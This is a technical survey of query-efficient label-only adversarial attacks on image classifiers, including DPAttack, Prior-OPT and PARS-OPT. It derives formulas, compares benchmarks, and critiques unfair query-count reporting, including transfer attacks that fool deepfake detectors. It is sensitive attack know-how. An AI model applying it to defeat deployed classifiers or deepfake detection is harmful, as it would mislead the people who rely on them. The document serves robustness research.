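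The saving can lead ADBA to adopt a worse vector, because $r$ is only an upper limit on the current vector's distance. Suppose that ADBA holds the vector with a value of 10 in the example above. Its boundary distance is 0.14, but ADBA has established only that it changes the label at 1. Flipping the first pair of signs gives a value of 2 and a distance of 0.70, and flipping the second pair gives a value of 8 and a distance of 0.175. Both new vectors change the label at 1, but only the second does at 0.5. ADBA therefore adopts the second, although its distance is greater than the current vector's. RayS would have rejected each flip with one query, because it would already have measured the current vector's exact distance. Wang and colleagues left the current vector out of the comparison because including it doubled the number of queries in preliminary tests and improved the result very little.

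An attacker can also flip individual signs at random instead of in blocks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, start from a misclassified image far from the original and use two queries per round. The first tests a slightly smaller perturbation, and the second tests the same perturbation with a small random share of its signs flipped, initially 0.1%. The attack keeps either change only if the image stays misclassified. In a targeted test on ImageNet, the attack kept 24.2% of the flips. Once more than half of the signs are right, a random flip is more likely to make a correct sign wrong than to fix a wrong one.

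### Do these searches recover the gradient's signs?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, argue that RayS and its relatives approximate the signs of the loss gradient, and they build an attack called DPAttack on that idea. The argument starts from the linear case, where a shorter boundary distance means a larger gain in loss. If RayS also picks blocks with large gradient entries at every level, its final vector $\hat{s}$ satisfies

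$$\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top \hat{s} \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|_1}{G}\,(1 - \varpi)$$

Here $G$ is an upper limit on the size of any gradient entry. The error term $\varpi$ adds up how far the chosen blocks fall short of the best ones, as a share of $\|g\|_1$. For a 224 by 224 image with normally distributed gradient entries and no selection error, this guarantees that about 59% of the signs are right. A single unusually large entry would weaken the guarantee considerably.

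The result depends on three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth enough for a linear approximation.
- Flipping a block changes the loss by at most a constant times the block's length.
- The blocks that RayS selects at each level are close to the best available.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. At each level, RayS goes through the blocks in order and keeps any flip that shortens the distance, rather than looking for the best block. The supporting proof also has a gap. It measures a block by the total absolute value of its gradient entries and assumes the change in loss grows with that total. A larger total makes a larger change possible, but the entries can also cancel. If two neighbouring coordinates have gradient entries of 1 and −1 and the same current sign, the total is 2, yet flipping both leaves the loss unchanged.

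For an exactly linear target, the conclusion holds without any assumption about block selection, because once RayS has a vector that reaches the boundary, a full pass of single flips corrects every sign. The conclusion may not hold for real networks. RayS lowered accuracy on the adversarial interpolation model by 28 points more than PGD did, even though PGD had the true gradient. An attack that only approximated the gradient's signs shouldn't be able to do that, so RayS must be finding something else on such models.

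Liu and colleagues also prove a result about random guessing. Suppose an attacker draws sign vectors independently and wants at least one with a cosine similarity of $\zeta$ or more to the gradient. For an image with $n$ coordinates, the number of draws that guarantees this with probability $1 - \delta$ is

$$M \ge -\ln(\delta)\; e^{C n \zeta^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR10 image with 3,072 coordinates, a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, setting $C = 1$ gives about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ draws. (The preprint prints $1.5^{13}$, which is less than 200.) The theorem is pessimistic, since a normal approximation gives about 47 million, but that is still far too many. For an ImageNet image, both methods give numbers with hundreds of digits.

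The theorem assumes independently drawn vectors, so it doesn't account for the way RayS keeps the flips that worked and builds on them. The preprint still presents the theorem as a guarantee for RayS with single flips.

### A starting vector from the image's own frequencies

RayS and ADBA start with every sign the same. DPAttack instead makes a patterned starting vector from the image itself, without a surrogate:

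1. Divide the image into square blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. It writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine.
2. For each pattern and colour channel, measure how much its strength varies between blocks.
3. Add random noise to the strengths, with more noise where the variation is larger, and convert the result back into pixels.
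4. Take the sign of the change at every coordinate.

Liu and colleagues chose this recipe after adding noise to one frequency at a time and measuring how much the loss rose. Networks tended to be most sensitive to coarse patterns, which also vary most in natural images. However, the correlation between sensitivity and natural variation differed between colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in two channels and 0.03 in the third. For an adversarially trained network, it was about 0.7 for brightness but −0.41 in one of the other channels.

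The next table shows how far an image had to move along different starting vectors before ResNet-50 changed its label.

| Starting vector | Average boundary distance |
|---|---|
| RayS | 0.518 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 |
| ADBA | 0.354 |
| Segments of alternating sign | 0.108 |
| Random coloured squares | 0.091 |
| Frequency-based noise | 0.078 |

The frequency-based vector came closest, but simple segments and squares were nearly as good. So most of the improvement seems to come from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign in moderately sized patches, much as Square Attack does, with a smaller gain from the frequency statistics.

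According to another theorem, the frequency-based vector agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance, on average. The proof assumes that the noise has a positive average correlation with a stand-in for the gradient. The procedure can't produce that correlation because any noise pattern is as likely as its opposite, which makes the average correlation with a fixed gradient zero. Matching the noise to sensitive frequencies can make strong agreement more common, but it makes strong disagreement more common too. An attacker benefits by drawing several vectors and keeping the one with the shortest distance to the decision boundary.

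Choosing a starting vector takes queries, although generating the candidates doesn't. DPAttack first compares vectors made with different block sizes at the same distances. It then compares the best one with a vector made from coloured squares, which takes about 13 queries. A second version uses a fixed block size and skips the first comparison. On ResNet-50, this version succeeded on 20.5% of images within five queries, while RayS succeeded on 2.0% and ADBA on none. But Liu and colleagues picked the block size with the highest average success rate in their tests, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance.

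### Gain cancellation and flipping whole runs

Liu and colleagues use the term "gain cancellation" for a problem that already appeared in the SignHunter example, where flipping two signs together corrected one and spoiled the other. Write $u$ for the gradient's true signs and $s$ for the current vector. For a block $B$ divided into parts $B_j$,

$$\Big|\sum_{i \in B} u_i s_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_j \Big|\sum_{i \in B_j} u_i s_i\Big|$$

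The left side is smaller when correct signs outnumber wrong ones in one part of the block and the reverse is true in another. Choosing separately whether to flip each part would then gain more than flipping or keeping the whole block.

Equal blocks cut across the patches in a patterned starting vector, so DPAttack treats each run of equal signs as a unit, which it splits only in rare cases on small images. It sorts the coordinates so that those starting at −1 come before those starting at +1, merges the runs into groups, and compares flips of two groups at a time, as ADBA does. Later rounds use smaller groups. If only one of the two flips changes the label, DPAttack compares it with an earlier successful candidate before accepting it, so it wastes fewer good flips than ADBA. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, block sizes of 4, 8 and 16 give about 20,000, 11,000 and 6,000 runs.

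Keeping a run whole avoids cancellation only if the gradient has the same sign throughout it. The proofs assume that the gradient is made up of regions of constant sign, but the preprint's measurements give this little support. It reports more than 50,000 regions per image, so they average at most about three coordinates each, compared with two for purely random signs. Around the largest 2% of gradient entries, the regions shrink to about one coordinate in convolutional networks and two in transformers. DPAttack's runs average between 7 and 25 coordinates, so many of them must contain conflicting gradient signs.

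The method still helps in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the starting vector and the search separately, using the fixed block sizes chosen in hindsight. The robust model had undergone adversarial training.

| Starting vector and search | ViT-B/32 | Robust WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign +1, equal blocks | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack's start, equal blocks | 77.0% | 37.0% |
| DPAttack's start, whole runs | 85.5% | 50.5% |

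With equal blocks, the better starting vector hardly helped on the transformer and lowered the success rate on the robust model by eight points. It clearly helped only when the search followed the vector's pattern. A surrogate's gradient signs also form a pattern that equal blocks would split, so starting from them could cause the same problem.

### DPAttack against RayS and ADBA

The main comparison used 200 images per target and a bound of 0.05 throughout. VGG-16 was trained on CIFAR10 and the other models on ImageNet. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per success for the version of DPAttack that chooses its own block size.

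| Target | Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 16.5%, 42 | 22.5%, 32 | 55.0%, 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 70.5%, 198 | 87.5%, 128 | 92.0%, 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 100%, 522 | 100%, 249 | 100%, 180 |
| ViT-B/32 | 50 | 10.5%, 42 | 17.0%, 36 | 30.0%, 25 |
| ViT-B/32 | 300 | 44.0%, 129 | 63.5%, 113 | 75.5%, 96 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 18.0%, 69 | 31.5%, 57 | 50.5%, 45 |
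| VGG-16 | 1,000 | 91.0%, 305 | 98.0%, 205 | 98.5%, 161 |
| Robust WideResNet-50 | 1,000 | 44.5%, 189 | 45.0%, 143 | 48.5%, 191 |

DPAttack's lead on standard models is largest when queries are scarce, which is when a good starting vector should matter most. The row with 5,000 queries gives the fairest comparison of query counts, because every attack succeeded on every image. ADBA halved RayS's average query count, and DPAttack cut it by another 28%. The median fell by a larger proportion, from 102 queries with ADBA to 39 with DPAttack.

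DPAttack's advantage nearly disappears on adversarially trained models. Its 3.5-point lead over ADBA on WideResNet-50 amounts to seven images, which could be chance, and it used more queries per success. With bounds of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.10 on the same model, its lead was one point or less. On a robust CIFAR10 model, all three attacks succeeded on 20% to 21% of images.

All these figures, and the preprint's claims about commercial services and avoiding detection, come from DPAttack's inventors. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues covers attacks published up to 2023, so it can't be used to check these figures or the earlier claims for ADBA. If the ResNet-50 result holds up, a label-only attacker now needs an average of 180 queries for an untargeted attack on an undefended network. That is not far above the 129 that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured for SignHunter with full access to the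 scores.

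## Adding surrogate gradients to label-only attacks

RayS and its successors search only among sign vectors. Sign-OPT, a label-only attack from 2020, allows any direction $\theta$ and measures the boundary distance $b(\theta)$ as a Euclidean length. It shortens this distance by gradient descent, so an attacker who has a surrogate can add the surrogate's gradient to the gradient estimate.

### One query for the sign of a slope

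Suppose the attacker has measured $b(\theta)$ and wants to know whether turning slightly towards a random direction $u$ would shorten it. As in RayS, one query at the old distance along the new direction is enough:

$$s(u) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } F\!\left(x + b(\theta)\,\dfrac{\theta + \sigma u}{\|\theta + \sigma u\|_2}\right) = y \\[2ex] -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a small step. A correct label means that the slope along $u$ is positive, and a wrong one that it is negative. Sign-OPT tests $q$ random directions and adds them up with their signs:

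$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{q} s(u_i)\, u_i$$

The sum approximates the gradient of $b$. The attack turns $\theta$ the opposite way, uses a few more queries to choose how far to turn, and repeats.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, write that keeping only the signs significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate. For a fixed number of directions, it lowers the cosine similarity with the true gradient by about a fifth. On a 224 by 224 colour image, 200 perpendicular directions would give a similarity of about 0.036 with exact slopes and 0.029 with signs. But each exact slope requires a binary search. If a search takes 20 queries, 200 queries would measure only ten slopes and give a similarity of about 0.008, so signs give a much more accurate estimate for the same number of queries.

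### A surrogate gradient for the boundary distance

The surrogate gradients in earlier sections were gradients of the loss at the current image. Sign-OPT instead uses the change in boundary distance with the direction $\theta$. The attacker measures that distance by binary search and can't differentiate through the search, even on a surrogate.

Ma and colleagues get around this with the surrogate's margin. Write $h(\theta, r)$ for the margin at distance $r$ along $\theta$, and $\hat{b}(\theta)$ for the surrogate's own boundary distance. The margin is zero at the boundary, so if a small turn raises the margin there, the boundary must have moved outwards. The implicit function theorem makes this exact:

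$$\nabla \hat{b}(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta, r)}{\partial h / \partial r} \quad \text{at } r = \hat{b}(\theta)$$

The denominator is a single number, normally negative because the margin falls as the image crosses the boundary. Without querying the target, the attacker therefore finds $\hat{b}(\theta)$ by binary search on the surrogate, holds that distance fixed, and computes the gradient of the margin by backpropagation.

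Surrogate gradients are harder to use in targeted attacks, because a direction that reaches the chosen class on the target model may never reach it on the surrogate. The attack then substitutes another incorrect class that the surrogate predicts along that direction, so the surrogate's gradient can point towards that class instead of the chosen one.

### Equal weights or measured weights

Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler of two attacks by Ma and colleagues, uses the surrogate's gradient as one of the $q$ directions. It makes the other $q - 1$ directions perpendicular to that gradient, finds the sign of the slope along each direction with one query per direction, and adds up the signed directions as before.

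Prior-OPT adds up only the random directions in this way. It then measures two slopes by binary search, one along the surrogate's gradient and one along the combined random direction, and weights each direction by its slope. P-RGF had the same weighting problem, but it used scores, so measuring a slope took only one extra query.

Let $\gamma$ be the cosine similarity between an estimate and the true gradient, and $\alpha$ the surrogate's own cosine. Ma and colleagues derive the expected value of $\gamma$ for Sign-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT, and close upper and lower limits for Prior-OPT. For an image with a large number of coordinates $D$, their formulas are very close to

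$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Sign-OPT:} \quad & \mathbb{E}[\gamma] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi D}} \\[1ex]
\text{Prior-Sign-OPT:} \quad & \mathbb{E}[\gamma] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}\left(|\alpha| + (q-1)\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\alpha^2)}{\pi D}}\right) \\[1ex]
\text{Prior-OPT:} \quad & \mathbb{E}[\gamma] \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{2(q-1)}{\pi D}}
\end{aligned}$$

For $D = 150{,}528$, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.0021 with the gradient. Adding these up over Sign-OPT's $q = 200$ directions gives 0.411. Dividing by the length of the summed vector, $\sqrt{200}$, gives a cosine of 0.029 between Sign-OPT's estimate and the gradient.

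Replacing one random direction with a surrogate gradient of cosine 0.1 makes the total $0.1 + 0.407 = 0.507$. Dividing by $\sqrt{200}$ gives a cosine of 0.036, well below the surrogate gradient's own 0.1. The surrogate gradient is nearly 50 times as informative as a typical random direction, but Prior-Sign-OPT gives both the same weight. Prior-OPT reaches 0.104, and Sign-OPT would need about 2,600 random directions to match it.

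| Surrogate's cosine | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.501 |

Even a perfect surrogate would raise Prior-Sign-OPT only to 0.071.

Ma and colleagues calculate that Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT whenever $\alpha^2$ exceeds $2/(\pi D)$, which here means a cosine above 0.002. This calculation leaves out the queries used by the binary searches. If each search takes 20 queries, an estimate takes 239 queries instead of 200, and Sign-OPT could use the extra 39 to try more random directions. The surrogate then needs a cosine of about 0.013 to make up for the added queries, which is still a low threshold.

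With several surrogates, Prior-OPT first removes from each gradient its components along the earlier ones. The sum of the squared cosines of the resulting vectors then replaces $\alpha^2$ in the formula. Each surrogate requires another binary search.

### Related, mismatched and multiple surrogates

Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on each target. The next table gives the mean Euclidean size of the change to the image after 2,000 and 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, so lower is better. An attack counts as a success if the change is below 16.4 for Inception-v4 or below 12.3 for the other targets. The first surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 for Inception-v4 and ResNet-50 for the other targets.

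| Attack | ResNet-101 | Inception-v4 | ViT | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 21.2, 4.8 | 48.2, 8.8 | 25.3, 4.6 | 53.4, 9.9 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 18.7, 3.0 | 42.4, 5.8 | 28.0, 4.9 | 52.9, 9.3 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 7.1, 2.2 | 18.1, 4.0 | 22.7, 5.2 | 39.4, 9.6 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 6.5, 2.0 | 13.4, 3.1 | 11.3, 3.6 | 18.0, 4.9 |

The formulas predict the pattern in the first two columns, where the surrogate is related to the target. On ResNet-101, Sign-OPT needed more than 5,000 queries to get as close to the original image as Prior-OPT did with 2,000.

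ResNet-50 was much less useful against the two transformers. It helped Prior-OPT early on, but after 10,000 queries the attack on ViT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate. The second surrogate for the transformers was ConViT, a transformer with some features of a convolutional network. Used alone against ViT, it reduced the final distance to 3.8, so most of the improvement in the last row comes from having a suitable surrogate.

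More surrogates helped as long as they were different. Against the Swin transformer, the distance after 10,000 queries fell from 9.6 with one surrogate to 3.7 with three and 2.6 with five. Against ResNet-101 it fell from 2.2 to 1.7 with three surrogates, and two more made almost no difference.

The most demanding mismatch was between CLIP, which was trained to match images with text from the internet, and surrogates that were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 on 51.4%, and Prior-OPT with five surrogates on 89.8%. The test used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have favoured the surrogates somewhat. Still, ResNet-50 helped far more here than against ViT, so a difference in architecture or training doesn't by itself determine how useful a surrogate is.

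### Where measured weights did worse

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT did better than Prior-Sign-OPT at first but usually fell behind later. After 20,000 queries on ViT, the mean distance was 8.3 for Sign-OPT. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it was 8.0 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 11.1 for Prior-OPT. Ma and colleagues suggest that binary searches waste queries when the surrogate's cosine is small. That can't be the whole explanation, because the searches add only about a fifth to the queries used per estimate, and Sign-OPT had already reached 10.1 after 15,000 queries.

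The formulas describe the accuracy of one estimate and don't show where a long series of steps will end. Prior-OPT may follow the surrogate to a direction where no small turn helps. An experiment without random directions shows how this can happen. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, an attacker who used only ResNet-50's gradient made almost no progress after 2,000 queries and finished at a distance of 53.4. Sign-OPT, which used only random directions, reached 13.2. GFCS needed its extra search directions for a similar reason.

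On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that SQBA, an older attack with a surrogate, and Prior-Sign-OPT did best, ahead of Prior-OPT. Image size probably explains part of this. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 coordinates, so 200 random directions already give Sign-OPT an expected cosine of 0.204. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 raises Prior-OPT to 0.225, but Sign-OPT would reach 0.223 by using the same 239 queries on random directions. Prior-OPT therefore needs a better surrogate on small images to justify its binary searches.

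Prior-OPT also did poorly when measured by the largest change to any pixel. On ViT, the mean after 10,000 queries was 0.064 for Sign-OPT and 0.123 for Prior-OPT with ResNet-50. Adding ConViT lowered Prior-OPT's mean only to 0.106. RayS wasn't part of this test, but in its own experiments it got below 0.05 on nearly every image with far fewer queries. An attacker working under an $\ell_\infty$ bound therefore has little reason to choose Prior-OPT.

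### PARS-OPT adds momentum

Prior-OPT improves the gradient estimate but still takes ordinary gradient steps. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the steps as well. It presents ARS-OPT, which uses no surrogate, and PARS-OPT, which does.

Both attacks keep a second direction $m$, which accumulates past gradient estimates. One round of PARS-OPT goes as follows:

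1. Mix the current direction with $m$ to get a lookahead direction, $\tilde{\theta} = (1-a)\theta + a m$. The attack recalculates the weight $a$ each round.
2. Estimate the gradient at $\tilde{\theta}$, as Prior-OPT does.
3. Step from $\tilde{\theta}$ against this estimate to get the new $\theta$.
4. Update $m$ with a rescaled version of the same estimate.

The rescaling corrects for random directions capturing only a small part of the gradient. With 150,528 coordinates, 200 directions and one surrogate, it multiplies the random part by nearly 1,200 and leaves the surrogate's part unchanged. The estimate for $m$ then equals the true gradient on average, though any single estimate is very noisy.

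For an idealised version of the attack, Xu and colleagues prove that the gap to the shortest boundary distance shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ after $T$ rounds, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for a variant of Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that $b(\theta)$ is smooth and convex. But $b(\theta)$ can't be convex, because making $\theta$ longer doesn't change it, and a convex function with that property must be constant. The theorem gives a reason to try momentum but doesn't guarantee the rate for a real attack, so the case for PARS-OPT depends on its measured results.

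The table gives mean Euclidean distances on ImageNet, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The suffix "-S" marks versions that draw their random directions from a smaller space of 56 by 56 values per colour channel, which is similar to using tiles.

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
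| Sign-OPT | 0 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 4.03 | 19.80 | 9.62 | 19.45 |
| PARS-OPT | 1 | 3.82 | 13.67 | 5.01 | 7.29 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 2 | 3.45 | 8.33 | 3.85 | 4.80 |

Momentum helped most in targeted attacks, where Prior-OPT had performed poorly. It added little to Prior-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. Against CLIP, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the success rate after 10,000 queries from 51.4% to 65.8%.

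Surrogates barely helped in targeted attacks. Two of them improved ARS-OPT by 0.37 on Inception-v4 and 0.06 on Swin, but made the attack worse when combined with the smaller search space. Searching among coarser patterns without any surrogate worked better. Surrogates helped more in untargeted attacks with few queries. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT with two surrogates had reached 9.9, compared with 25.0 for ARS-OPT-S.

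### Did the older attacks weight their surrogates badly?

Two older label-only attacks also use a surrogate. Ma and colleagues argue that these attacks set the surrogate's weight empirically and can't weight it properly when its gradient is far from the target's.

The 2019 Biased Boundary Attack (BBA) builds on the Boundary Attack, a random walk that starts at a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the image misclassified. BBA biases the random steps towards smooth noise, selected regions of the image and the surrogate's gradient. A fixed setting, with a suggested value of 0.3, controls the surrogate's influence regardless of how well its gradient has been working.

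*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) describes SQBA, an attack that starts from an image made on the surrogate. SQBA computes surrogate gradients at several points between that image and the original, and follows the one that gets closest to the original while the target still misclassifies the image. When the steps become short, it stops using the surrogate and estimates the gradient from random directions, as HopSkipJump does. The threshold for a short step is hand-picked, but the timing of the switch still depends on the target's outputs.

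Using a mismatched surrogate is the clearest test of the criticism. The table shows the success rates Ma and colleagues measured after 10,000 queries against three transformers. Every attack with a surrogate used ResNet-50.

| Attack | ViT | GC ViT | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no surrogate | 96.7% | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| SQBA | 95.7% | 89.2% | 83.2% |
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 98.3% | 85.9% | 74.7% |
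| Prior-OPT | 97.3% | 90.7% | 73.0% |
| BBA | 74.0% | 67.5% | 59.9% |

SQBA gained up to 13 points over HopSkipJump, whose estimator it falls back on, and lost at most one. Prior-OPT gained up to five points over Sign-OPT and lost at most two. SQBA's crude switch therefore worked at least as well with a poor surrogate as Prior-OPT's measured weights. Part of SQBA's gain comes from its transferred starting image, but on Swin it stayed ahead even when Prior-OPT also started from a transferred example, which raised Prior-OPT's rate to 76.4%.

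The criticism fits BBA better, although Ma and colleagues put it at a disadvantage by switching off its noise and region biases and keeping only the surrogate. A fixed weight is not always the worse choice, however. In the targeted attacks on Swin that Xu and colleagues report, BBA beat Prior-OPT at every query budget when both used ResNet-50, finishing at 15.98 against 19.45.

With a suitable surrogate, Prior-OPT eventually beat both older attacks on ImageNet. Early results depended much more on the starting image. The next table shows success rates after 1,000 queries, first with each attack's usual starting image and then with a PGD example made on the surrogate. The surrogate was ConViT for the transformer targets and ResNet-50 for ResNet-101.

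| Attack | ViT | GC ViT | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | 19.0%, 69.9% | 10.7%, 51.7% | 47.6%, 89.8% |
| SQBA | 55.9%, 67.1% | 38.1%, 50.2% | 78.7%, 88.5% |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 8.4%, 83.8% | 1.7%, 63.4% | 10.9%, 94.5% |
| Prior-OPT | 26.2%, 83.6% | 10.0%, 63.2% | 42.0%, 94.6% |

SQBA led by a wide margin when the attacks used their usual starting points, but the two newer attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, led when every attack started from a PGD example. Those two performed almost equally in that case, so careful weighting can't be the reason for their lead at this budget.

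The same effect complicates Park and colleagues' claim that SQBA succeeded about five times as often as its rivals at 100 and 250 queries. On VGG-16 with a ResNet-18 surrogate, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and BBA on 6.3%, but SQBA started from a transferred image and BBA from random noise. Over the next 900 queries, SQBA's success rate rose by 15 percentage points and BBA's by 34. Most of SQBA's early lead probably came from transfer, and the lead disappeared in later tests where BBA also started from a transferred image.

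## Whether the reported query savings are measured fairly

Most published query counts come from the people who invented the attack. They choose the settings, the surrogate, the bound and the way of averaging, and any of these can change a result by more than the new method does. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 black-box attacks and complained that papers on new attacks often don't compare them with the best existing ones. The comparisons that papers do make may also be unfair.

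### Settings taken from another attack

When Lord and colleagues tested GFCS, they ran P-RGF twice, first with its default settings and then with those of ODS-RGF, a later attack built on P-RGF. The second run used ten random directions per estimate instead of 50, and a step length of 0.5. P-RGF's median on VGG-16 fell from 128 queries to 48. ODS-RGF needed 44, so the settings accounted for 80 of the 84 queries separating the two attacks' medians. On Inception-v3, they accounted for 192 of 205. On ResNet-50, P-RGF with ODS-RGF's settings needed a median of 16 queries, compared with 33 for ODS-RGF.

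ODS-RGF's better search directions therefore saved very few queries in these tests, which were untargeted and used an $\ell_2$ bound. Its inventors reported their largest gains for targeted attacks, which Lord and colleagues didn't repeat for P-RGF. Step size made an even bigger difference to SimBA-ODS, where a step ten times as long cut the median query count by a factor of about eight on all three targets.

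Details of the code also affect the comparison. Inception-v3 takes larger images than most surrogates, and some published attacks passed these images to the surrogate without rescaling them. Lord and colleagues added the rescaling to every attack they tested. They also objected to the common practice of running SimBA with no bound on the size of the perturbation and then counting the attack as a failure if it exceeds one.

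More computation doesn't always help older attacks. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues found that transfer attacks with momentum, such as MI-FGSM, got worse when they ran for more rounds. Giving every attack the same large number of rounds would therefore put these attacks at a disadvantage.

Inventors naturally tune their own attack, then run its rivals with defaults that may have suited a different dataset or bound.

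### What an average leaves out

Suppose two attacks run on the same ten images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Both fool the target on seven images after 100 queries each. Attack A fails on the other three, while attack B succeeds on them after 4,000 queries each. B is at least as good as A on every image, but it looks worse when queries are averaged only over successful attacks, as is usual, because its average is 1,270 and A's is 100.

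| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 100% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 100 | 1,270 |
| Median queries, successes only | 100 | 100 |
| Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | 3,070 | 1,270 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 4,386 | 1,270 |

The mean over successes makes A look nearly 13 times as efficient as B because it leaves out A's three failures. The median is the same for both attacks and doesn't reflect the three difficult images. If failures are counted at the query limit, B has the lower mean, but the size of the difference depends on the limit. With a limit of 5,000 queries, A's mean would be 1,570 and B's would still be 1,270.

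The same reversal occurs in the SignHunter tests on MNIST under the $\ell_2$ bound. NES used about a third as many queries per successful attack as SignHunter but failed far more often. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES averages about 6,400 queries per attack and SignHunter about 1,400.

Lord and colleagues report medians rather than means, because a few very long attacks dominate the means. For example, P-RGF's inventors measured a mean of 745 queries on Inception-v3 and 265 on ResNet-50. With the same surrogate, bound and query limit, Lord and colleagues measured medians of 282 and 62. The two groups ran different code, so the very long attacks may not explain the whole gap.

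The long tail of query counts comes largely from particular images. Zheng and colleagues found some ImageNet images on which every query-based attack failed or needed very many queries, and their plots showed these images far from the target's decision boundary. The choice of images could therefore distort a comparison, but the researchers found little sign of this in samples of the usual size. Five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class, gave similar results and the same ranking of attacks.

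Many recent tests use fewer images. The DPAttack test used 200 per target. At a success rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 images. A lead of two or three points in such a test could easily be due to chance, although running both attacks on the same images usually reduces the uncertainty about the difference.

A graph of the success rate against the number of queries avoids most of these problems. In the example, the curves for A and B would match up to 4,000 queries, and then B's would rise to 100%. Lord and colleagues publish such graphs with confidence intervals.

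### Surrogates that resemble their targets

In most ImageNet tests, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same photographs. Many tests also pair similar architectures, such as VGG-19 and VGG-16. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much such similarities help attacks transfer. They trained 60 classifiers to tell real face images from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets.

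Each detector served as a surrogate against each of the others, giving 3,540 ordered pairs. The attacker tried to make the target classify a manipulated image as real, within an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. Mamede and colleagues used 2,000 images and two attacks. One was a version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The other, CW-EOT, lowers the margin averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both attacks fooled the surrogate on more than 99% of images, but on average AutoAttack's images fooled the other detectors only 7.2% of the time and CW-EOT's 19.5%.

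The table gives the percentage-point gain in success rate when the surrogate and target shared one characteristic, with the other characteristics held fixed.

| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These gains are large compared with the averages of 7.2% and 19.5%. If ImageNet classifiers behave similarly, the usual tests give the attacker a surrogate near the favourable end of the range. The effect sizes may not carry over, though, because Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, and many were poor at recognising kinds of manipulation missing from their training data.

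The choice of surrogate also affects which attack looks better. Averaged over all pairs, CW-EOT led AutoAttack by 12.3 points. Sharing the exact architecture helped AutoAttack 8.9 points more than CW-EOT, while sharing training data helped CW-EOT 15.8 points more than AutoAttack. Testing only one kind of pair could therefore make CW-EOT's lead look narrow or very wide.

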